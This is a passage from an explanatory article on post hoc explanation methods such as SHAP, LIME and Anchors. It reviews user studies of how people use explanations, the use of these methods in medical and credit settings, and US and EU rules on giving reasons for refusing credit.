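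The third row covers an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this analyst no warning. The scores alone don't strongly support this, because weak similarity means the maps from the flawed and sound models do differ. But the difference is hard to use, because an analyst normally has no sound model for comparison, and no map of an untagged image can highlight a tag that isn't there.

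None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when someone had defined each as a concept to test.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

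| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when they had been warned. The explanations were of some use even without a warning, since all three lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and influence functions lowered the sound model's rating by the same amount.

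These results conflict with the husky and wolf experiment, in which most students noticed the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. Those students saw pictures that contained the snow, which filled much of the image and has an obvious connection with wolves. The participants in the later study judged dog breeds, so the result is only indirect evidence about radiologists, who might notice more on an X-ray or be too used to hospital tags to think about them.

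*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the negative conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. This can show that an explanation contains useful information, but an analyst who has only a suspicious model, and no sound one to compare it with, still has to recognise that information.

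### Looking for shortcuts in the data

Another approach is to check the images before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses separate models to detect particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate COVID-19 patients from other people with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

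This can prevent a bad model from being trained, and it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting a map. But it still requires a list of possible shortcuts to check. A dataset with no difference in sharpness or contrast between diagnoses could still have a different style of laterality marker for each one.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large collections and selects images for people to review. This helps address a difficulty Janizek mentions in the Allen School's account, that a model may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and the problem becomes clear only after someone has looked at many. Better data collection would prevent some shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians should help identify likely confounders.

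### Causal readings in clinical research

Clinical researchers also use SHAP to describe which patient characteristics go with a high predicted risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues, who note that many people consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions, warn against treating these characteristics as causes of disease. A high SHAP value shows an association that the model has learned, and the feature may be a proxy for something nobody measured.

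Their own example shows how easy it is to confuse a model's prediction with a patient's risk. They trained a random forest on 1,189 records from five hospital systems to identify coronary artery disease, then plotted the SHAP values for all the patients. They write that negative values "lower disease risk" and positive ones increase it, but the values measure how much each feature lowers or raises the model's prediction.

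The difference matters for a feature such as chest pain during exercise, one of the 11 in their data. The pain is a symptom of the disease, so it can correctly receive a large positive SHAP value in a model that detects the disease. A drug that only relieved the pain might lower the model's prediction, but it wouldn't clear the patient's arteries. Age, cholesterol and chest pain all appear in the same plot, and their SHAP values don't distinguish causes from symptoms.

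Even the size of an effect can be confusing. For one patient, the SHAP values add up to −0.1915, which Padmanabhan and colleagues describe as a risk about 36% lower than average. From these figures, the patient's predicted risk works out to about 34%, which is 19 percentage points below the average of 53%. A reader who took the 36% as percentage points would think the difference was almost twice as large.

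The guide is meant to teach the methods, so it did not hold back any patients for testing. A clinical study would need to test the model on held-back patients and again at a hospital outside the training data. The five hospital systems may have recorded measurements differently, or their patients may have had different rates of disease. If so, a column that reveals the hospital could get a high SHAP value in the same way as a marker on an X-ray. Researchers would need a trial or a causal analysis of the patients themselves to learn whether changing a risk factor would help them.

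## What people do with the explanations

The usefulness of an explanation depends partly on its readers. A clinician can misread a SHAP value as a cause of disease even when the plot is accurate. Researchers have tested readers for three things. They measure trust by asking people how confident they are in a model, or by counting how often they follow its advice. They measure understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do or to say what a plot means. They measure decision quality by checking whether people's final decisions are right.

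An explanation can change how confident people are in a score, how well they can predict it, or what they decide, without changing the other two. A loan officer who learns that steady income added 40 points to our applicant's score may feel more confident in it, yet be unable to say how a new debt would change it, and approve the same loans as before.

### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. Five examined their model with the SHAP package. The other six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model itself from plots. The researchers had planted common problems in the data and asked questions designed to expose them. They counted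 a problem as noticed if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

| Planted problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |

That is 11 catches out of a possible 44. The participants did better on two questions that depended less on reading a plot. Ten doubted whether a model trained on 1994 data should be used today, and eight saw that explanations of 20 misclassified people were not enough to improve the model.

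Participants were nevertheless confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with the plot, and concluded, "All's good!" The plot correctly showed that the model had learned the false spike at age 38, but the user took this evidence of a fault as confirmation that there was none. Because every participant had a tool, the experiment can't show whether the plots helped people find more problems than they would have found without them.

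A survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience used the same models. Some participants saw the real plots, and others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. The rearranged plots lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change ratings of whether it was ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral.

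GAM users read their plots more accurately than SHAP users and with less mental effort. The two groups were looking at different models of similar accuracy, so the comparison covers the models as well as the explanations. Across both groups, only 5.6% of people could accurately describe the score axis on a plot of a single prediction, and more than half didn't know what it meant or got it wrong. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model, though Kaur and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

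### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested understanding more directly by having 32 students predict the outputs of neural networks. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted incomes from census data. In one test, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the output for new cases. In the other, they saw a case with its output and predicted what the network would do with an edited copy. They did each test without explanations and then repeated it with explanations from one of five methods. The networks were wrong on half of the cases, so the students could not do well just by giving the right answer.

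LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point, with an interval of about −9 to +11.

The census result was the only clear improvement among the ten combinations of method and data. If none of the methods worked, chance would produce at least one result this striking in about 13% of such experiments. The students were also answering the same questions a second time, which may have helped, although gains on the census data were 5 points or less with the other four methods. The result is encouraging for LIME, but someone should repeat the experiment with more people.

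One review suggests why LIME did less well on text. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the rating negative, but all five words in LIME's explanation had weights below 0.04. LIME deletes words from a text, so the weight of "human" describes the effect of removing that word, not of replacing it with "devoid". For census records, LIME swaps one value for another, which is closer to the edits the students had to judge.

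Galinkin describes a related experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification. Explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients gave them no advantage. They did better with the weights of a simple linear model that imitated the language model across the whole collection of reviews. This suggests that, for this task, a description of the model's general behaviour can be more useful than explanations of single reviews.

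Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, including the film reviews, where it had made no measurable difference to the students' accuracy. For reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The experiment therefore found no evidence that higher-rated explanations are more useful, though it did not rule this out.

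This is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking whether people like them. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) have a large language model rate explanations from SHAP, LIME and other methods on qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.69. Using the model in place of people would make ratings much cheaper to collect, but no better as a guide to what people can do with an explanation.

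### Deciding with an AI's advice

Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues, including LIME's inventor Marco Tulio Ribeiro, looked at earlier experiments in which explanations had seemed to improve decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) points out that the AI alone would have done better in nearly all of them. In the 2018 study of low blood oxygen during surgery, for example, the anaesthetists' AUC was 0.66 without help and 0.78 with it, while the AI alone reached 0.81.

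When an AI is better than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it will improve their decisions, even an explanation with no useful content. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, with about 100 completing each version of each task. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. LIME chose which words to highlight in the reviews, and a person wrote the explanations for the logic questions.

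| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw LIME's highlights | 88% |

People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't help significantly more than a plain confidence score on any task. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than LIME's, so errors in LIME's explanations were probably not the main reason explanations didn't help more.

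Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews. Someone who accepts one more correct recommendation and one more incorrect one because of the highlights ends up with the same score.

Book reviews were an exception, where the explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the workers noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

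They also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then accepted fewer of its doubtful recommendations, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people who doubt a recommendation still have to work out the right answer themselves.

Crowd workers had little at stake, and they learned after every answer whether it was right. Most doctors and lenders don't get feedback that quickly, so they may find it even harder to learn when to ignore an AI.

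### Why spotting a flaw is easier than judging a case

In the 2016 husky and wolf experiment, fewer students trusted a bad classifier after seeing LIME's explanations. The students were judging the classifier as a whole from several predictions, and the snow the classifier relied on was easy to see and obviously irrelevant to telling huskies from wolves.

A loan officer has to judge one prediction from a model that is usually right, and a wrong prediction can rest on sensible features. Suppose our applicant is about to lose her job. The model still scores her at 80, and an accurate explanation still shows that her steady income and low debt raised the score, so nothing looks suspicious. The explanation shows why the score is high, but the officer needs to know whether it is too high. An explanation can help if the model has relied on something it shouldn't have, or if the officer knows that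 one of the entries is out of date.

Even people judging a whole model may miss a flaw that is less obvious than a reliance on snow. The data scientists could see on the screen that predicted incomes jumped at age 38, but to find the flaw they had to ask why 38-year-olds would be so unusual.

### Fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, studied three professional fraud analysts using a model from a working fraud prevention system. The analysts reviewed transactions with the data alone, with the data and the model's score, or with the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, Tree SHAP or TreeInterpreter, which uses the older path method for trees.

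The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, when they had only the data. When they were also shown the model's score, they were more accurate with explanations than without them. Explanations therefore looked worth adding for a company that had already decided to show its analysts a score, but a company that cared only about accuracy would have done better to show neither the score nor the explanations.

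Half of the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to ordinary work, where fraud is rarer. A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), used a set-up closer to that work. It also added, as a control, an ad hoc explanation that the researchers expected to be worse than the others. It found no evidence that any of the three methods helped the analysts more than the score alone did. Both experiments had only three participants, too few to show much about how analysts differ.

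### Clinicians

Much of the medical evidence is about trust. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support. More than 80% used post hoc methods such as SHAP or Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps for image networks. A typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust, but often increased their mental effort too.

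In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that combined SHAP values with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Nobody read the same predictions without an explanation or made a diagnosis that the researchers could check. The survey is good evidence that cardiologists would accept such reports, which matters for getting them to use a system, but it doesn't show that the reports would improve their diagnoses.

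The heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also liked SHAP. They found the coloured bars quick to read, although several first needed someone to explain the axis. One approved of a plot because its top feature "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Agreement with medical knowledge is a reasonable check on a model, but a plot that only confirms a doctor's first guess gives the doctor no reason to reconsider that guess.

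In a trial reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggestion, or the suggestion with a simple list of the features behind it. The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase their influence. There was no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations had affected their prescriptions.

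Unlike the crowd workers, the doctors did not become more likely to follow the AI when given explanations. A dose that moves towards an AI's suggestion is also better for the patient only if the suggestion is good.

A more recent study of skin diagnosis appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to DHInsights, primary care doctors and people without medical training judged images of skin lesions with the help of an AI prediction. Some also saw an explanation written by a large language model or pictures of similar conditions. The study compared explanations with the prediction alone, but did not test SHAP or LIME. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the written explanations raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong, and that people often found vague reasons more convincing. The clinicians were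 better at resisting wrong advice and did best with the prediction alone.

People who read an explanation before forming their own view relied on the AI more, so the findings suggest asking users to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. A hospital could try this with SHAP plots without changing the model or the explanation.

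## What laws and supervisors ask for

Lenders and insurers often have to explain their models, whether or not the explanations improve anyone's decisions. A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for that one decision. The firm needs to understand the model well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and its supervisor needs evidence that the firm does. LIME and SHAP explain single predictions, so they fit the applicant's need most directly, but the firm and its supervisor also have to judge the model as a whole.

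### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns down an applicant must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the main reasons specifically. A lender can't simply write that the applicant missed the passing score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9*, the part on refusals, requires the lender's reasons to describe accurately the factors it scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason. It also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. A letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short, so the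 applicant may not learn what to change.

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, both for systems that give points for each factor. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. The lender can use the average among applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, or the average among all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar.

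For a model that adds up points for each factor, both methods give the same numbers as interventional SHAP. The SHAP value for income is the applicant's points for income minus the average points for income in the background data, so choosing a comparison group means choosing the background data. A boosted-tree model has no separate points for each factor. SHAP values can be used instead, but the commentary does not explain how to judge whether the results are "substantially similar" without original points to compare.

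### From SHAP values to a refusal letter

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by adding up points for four factors, and the lender refuses an applicant who scored 52 when the passing score is 60. The lender first decides which output to explain, here the score, then picks a comparison group and calculates the SHAP values.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | SHAP value | Average, just passed | SHAP value |
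|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 24 | −12 | 14 | −2 |
| Debt | 14 | 18 | −4 | 20 | −6 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 13 | −3 | 15 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 16 | 17 | −1 | 12 | +4 |
| Total | 52 | 72 | −20 | 61 | −9 |

The lender discards positive values and ranks the rest, starting with the most negative. A letter that gives two reasons lists income and debt if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, but debt and length of credit history if it compares the applicant with people who barely passed. Those people also had low incomes, so income does little to distinguish the applicant from them.

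The commentary allows either comparison. The second is probably more useful to someone who plans to apply again, because it shows how she differs from people who narrowly passed. It still doesn't tell her what would be enough, since matching their average on debt would add only 6 of the 8 points she needs. The values for debt and credit history are also only a point apart, so their order could reverse if the sample of people who narrowly passed is small.

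A real model may have several columns for what an applicant would consider one reason. If three columns about debt each have a value of −3, debt accounts for −9 in total, but each column alone may rank below the top four. The lender therefore has to decide which columns to group before ranking them. It must then turn the column names into words, and a standard phrase can misdescribe a reason that the attribution identified correctly.

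The commentary limits the reasons to factors that the lender scored, so interventional SHAP is better for finding them than conditional SHAP, which can credit a feature the model never uses. Either version can miss the real reason for a refusal, because it explains only the score. If the lender automatically rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy, the letter must name the bankruptcy, whatever the SHAP values are. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

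Interactions between features cause a further difficulty. In the original loan model, an applicant with neither steady income nor low debt scores 20. Suppose half of all applicants have steady income and, independently, half have low debt. Compared with all applicants, her SHAP values are −17.5 for income and −7.5 for debt. If the passing score is 50, steady income alone would get her the loan, while low debt alone would raise her score only to 30. A letter that lists both reasons in the right order is accurate, but it doesn't tell her which change would have been enough to get the loan.

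FinRegLab, a research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University tested how well such tools work on credit models. Their 2022 report covered products from seven companies as well as open-source methods. Some tools reliably identified the features behind refusals, even for complex models, but no tool was best at every task. This supports using attributions for refusal letters, but a lender can't assume that its tool works on its own model. One way to check is to replace the values of the factors named in a letter with values typical of approved applicants, and see whether the score rises more than when other factors are changed.

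### The withdrawn circulars

When it announced *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that this applied even if the lender could not accurately identify the reasons. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy.

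The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) concerned the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample letters. A lender may not tick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the true one. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes that her profession predicts her income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history", such as the type of shop.

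SHAP helps with the first case because it would assign credit to the profession column. It may not help with the second. If the lender buys a "spending score" from another company and uses it as one feature, SHAP can show that the score mattered but not which purchases lowered it.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance costs, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated on 2 April 2026, still lists both circulars as withdrawn.

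The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars interpreted existing law and created no new duties. The Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, and the official commentary, which supported much of the 2023 circular, has not been withdrawn. But lenders no longer have the CFPB's account of how these rules apply to complex models, and they face less pressure to follow the rules. State authorities and other federal agencies can still enforce the law.

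Regulation B changed in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. One change, effective from 21 July, removes the "effects test", which could make a lender liable for a neutral-looking practice that had unequal results. Comparing approval rates by group can still reveal a gap, but the gap now carries less legal weight under this regulation.

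### What US banks must understand about their models

Guidance on model risk serves the bank and its supervisor. Model risk is the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. The main US text used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued jointly in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026.

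The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers credit models built from boosted trees but excludes generative AI and AI agents. Banks should check that a model's design makes sense. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

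The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded a booklet from its examiners' handbook that had dealt with explainability more directly. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), the booklet called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. They had not yet done so in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA.

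A US bank is therefore legally required to give accurate reasons to each person it refuses, but the guidance on understanding the model behind those reasons is optional. In practice the bank can't fully separate the two, because someone there has to know the model well enough to tell whether the reasons in its letters are true.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes certain important decisions about them automatically. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

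A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough.

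The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, not a feature attribution. The lender might tell the applicant who scored 20, "With steady income, you would have scored 50 and received the loan." Her SHAP values of −17.5 and −7.5 don't show this, but the lender can find it by running the model again with steady income. The ruling doesn't prohibit SHAP values, but a bare list of them would be a poor way to give the explanation the Court described.

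Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court did not accept this as an automatic reason to refuse. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 lets people affected by a significant decision ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements, unless other EU law already gives them this right.

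The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR right already applies. Article 13's duty to help a bank interpret a model wouldn't guarantee the customer a useful explanation, since the bank's analysts may understand a SHAP plot that the customer can't.

### When guidance names LIME and SHAP

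None of these US or EU legal texts requires a lender to use LIME or SHAP. Two pieces of guidance name such methods, but only as options. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance, which is not a statutory code, discusses both methods and their limits. It advises organisations to use a black box only after considering the risks and whether they can explain it adequately.

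The International Association of Insurance Supervisors went further in a July 2025 paper. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, supervisors could let an insurer use a complex model only if it also uses tools "such as Shapley values or LIME", while recognising the tools' limitations. If the risks are high or the tools inadequate, the insurer could consider a simpler model.

| Text | Who gets the explanation | Method |
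|---|---|---|
| Regulation B commentary | Refused applicant | Any suitable one, with two comparisons of points as examples |
| US model risk guidance (2026) | Bank | "Interpretability measures", not specified |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Person affected | Not specified |
| AI Act Articles 13 and 86 | Organisation using the system; person affected | Not specified |
| ICO guidance | Mainly the person affected | LIME, SHAP and others as options |
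| Insurance supervisors' paper | Insurer, supervisor and customer | Shapley values or LIME as a possible condition |

A requirement to use LIME or SHAP is easy to meet without achieving much. An insurer can install the SHAP package in an afternoon, and an inspector who checks only that it is installed learns nothing about the background data, the features or whether anyone acts on the results. A model's owner can also disguise the model so that both methods give harmless-looking explanations.

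The insurance supervisors' paper gives the example of an insurer using SHAP to tell a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, her vehicle type 30% and her location 20%. These percentages are easy to read, but unlike the original SHAP values, they don't show whether the vehicle raised or lowered the premium, by how much, or compared with whom. The customer therefore has little to check or act on.

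Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious in a paper published by the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements in September 2025. They warn that explanations can be inaccurate, unstable, or plausible but misleading, and may not hold for a wider group of cases. They also warn that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

They suggest that supervisors may need to require several methods, because one may not be informative enough for everyone who needs an explanation. That makes sense if each method has a stated purpose, such as SHAP for refusal reasons and a counterfactual for advice. Without such a rule, more methods would give a firm more explanations to choose from. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed often chose between conflicting explanations by habit or intuition.

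The paper also illustrates how much supervisors have to learn. A footnote describes LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors whose changes leave the result more similar to the original. This confuses the weight LIME gives an altered copy with the weight of a factor in the explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that authorities will have to train their staff to understand what firms submit, and warn that this will not be easy.

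### Readable models or complex models with safeguards

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that these methods are the wrong solution for high-stakes decisions and that developers should build readable models instead. LIME's inventors had accepted that an explanation often can't be completely faithful to a black box, and Rudin treats this as a reason not to rely on such explanations. If a simple explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell which group their case is in.

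This criticism applies most directly to surrogate models such as LIME's. SHAP values always add up to the prediction, so they are not wrong in the same way. But many models can give an applicant the same SHAP values and still make different predictions when she changes her income. With a short scoring sheet, she could work out the effect of that change herself.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. She argues that when the data come in columns with clear meanings, simple and complex models often differ little in accuracy once the analyst has prepared the data well. In one of her examples, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the proprietary COMPAS tool. The rules may not be fair, since one of them uses sex, but anyone can see this and object to it.

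Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that banning complex models could stop banks and insurers from managing risk better and improving their service. They would let firms use a model that falls somewhat short of explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, firms would regularly test whether its outputs stay stable, monitor it, add human oversight and install automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. Firms would also have to be ready to quickly stop using the model in high-impact uses. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain kinds of lending or limit how far they can lower the requirement.

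Most of these safeguards would help a bank detect a model that is failing in general but would do little for an individual applicant. Monitoring can't show why an applicant was refused or whether her file contained a mistake, even if it shows that the model's predictions are right 95% of the time. Human oversight is also a weak substitute for understanding, given the experiments in which explanations made people no better at rejecting wrong advice.

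The two sides disagree less about what a firm should do before it adopts a complex model. Rudin proposes, as a weaker alternative to a ban, that anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in various scenarios. They also cite a Canadian report's view that complex models are not always more accurate.

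This comparison takes a lender little work, since it already has the data and past outcomes, and would often settle which model to use. If a scoring sheet predicts defaults as well as boosted trees do, the lender gains nothing from the more complex model and can use the sheet without having to defend SHAP settings. If the trees are clearly better, they may let the lender approve reliable borrowers whom the scoring sheet would refuse, a benefit to weigh against less certain explanations. Even then, a US lender must give accurate reasons for a refusal, so it has to establish why its model refused an applicant before it can write a lawful refusal letter.

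## From LIME to Anchors and CheckList

A lender that knows why its model refused one applicant may want to know which other applicants the same reason covers. The lender can't learn this from a LIME explanation, because the weights describe the model's behaviour near one case but don't show how far "near" extends. LIME's inventors tried to fix this in 2018, and over the next four years their work moved from explaining predictions to testing models.

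In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) call this fault unclear coverage. When they used LIME to explain why a neural network judged "This movie is not bad" to be positive, "not" received a positive weight. The word has the opposite effect in a review that calls a film "not good". Each explanation can be accurate near its own sentence and still mislead a reader who applies it to the other.

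### Rules that hold a prediction in place

An anchor is a rule under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same, even if the rest of the input changes. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that the text contains both "not" and "bad". If a text lacks either word, the rule doesn't apply, and the reader knows that the explanation doesn't cover that text.

Two quantities describe a rule A for an input x:

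prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

cov(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Here f is the model and z is a random altered copy of x. Precision is the share of copies satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as x. Coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. The method searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those shown with 95% confidence to have a precision of at least 95%.

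In a made-up version of the film example, each altered copy keeps each of the five words with a probability of one half. A dropped "not" becomes "very", and a dropped "bad" becomes "good". The other three words don't matter, and the model classifies all four combinations correctly.

| Words that must stay | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| "movie" | 50% | 50% |
| "not" | 50% | 50% |
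| "bad" | 50% | 50% |
| "not" and "bad" | 100% | 25% |

Keeping only "not" is no better than keeping only "movie", because "not good" is as likely as "not bad". Only keeping "not" and "bad" together guarantees a positive prediction.

The search starts with the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by querying the model on altered copies, since it can't calculate the precision exactly. To save queries, it treats the choice between candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. At each step it draws one copy for the candidate that looks best so far and one for the rival that could still turn out to be better. It stops when the rival can no longer be ahead by more than a small tolerance. Confirming a good rule still takes a fair number of queries. Even if every copy gets the same prediction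 as the original, it takes 59 copies to be 95% sure that precision is above 95%.

Ribeiro and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates at each step. In the film example, all five one-word rules have a precision of 50%, so a search that kept only one candidate might pick "movie" and then be stuck with a useless word. The beam search keeps all five and finds "not" and "bad" in the second round.

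An anchor explains the category a model assigns rather than a score. If the lender in the original loan example approves anyone who scores at least 50, "steady income" is an anchor for our applicant's approval because everyone with steady income scores at least that much. SHAP with a baseline of zero gave income 40 points and low debt 20, but those values don't show that she would have been approved without the low debt.

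### Anchors against LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use either kind of explanation to predict a model's output on new cases. The 26 participants were students with some training in machine learning. The researchers asked them to predict only when very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know". The models predicted income from census data, predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and answered questions about two photographs. The table shows the results after participants saw one explanation.

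| Model | LIME: cases attempted | LIME: correct when attempted | Anchor: cases attempted | Anchor: correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Rearrest | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| First photograph | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Second photograph | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

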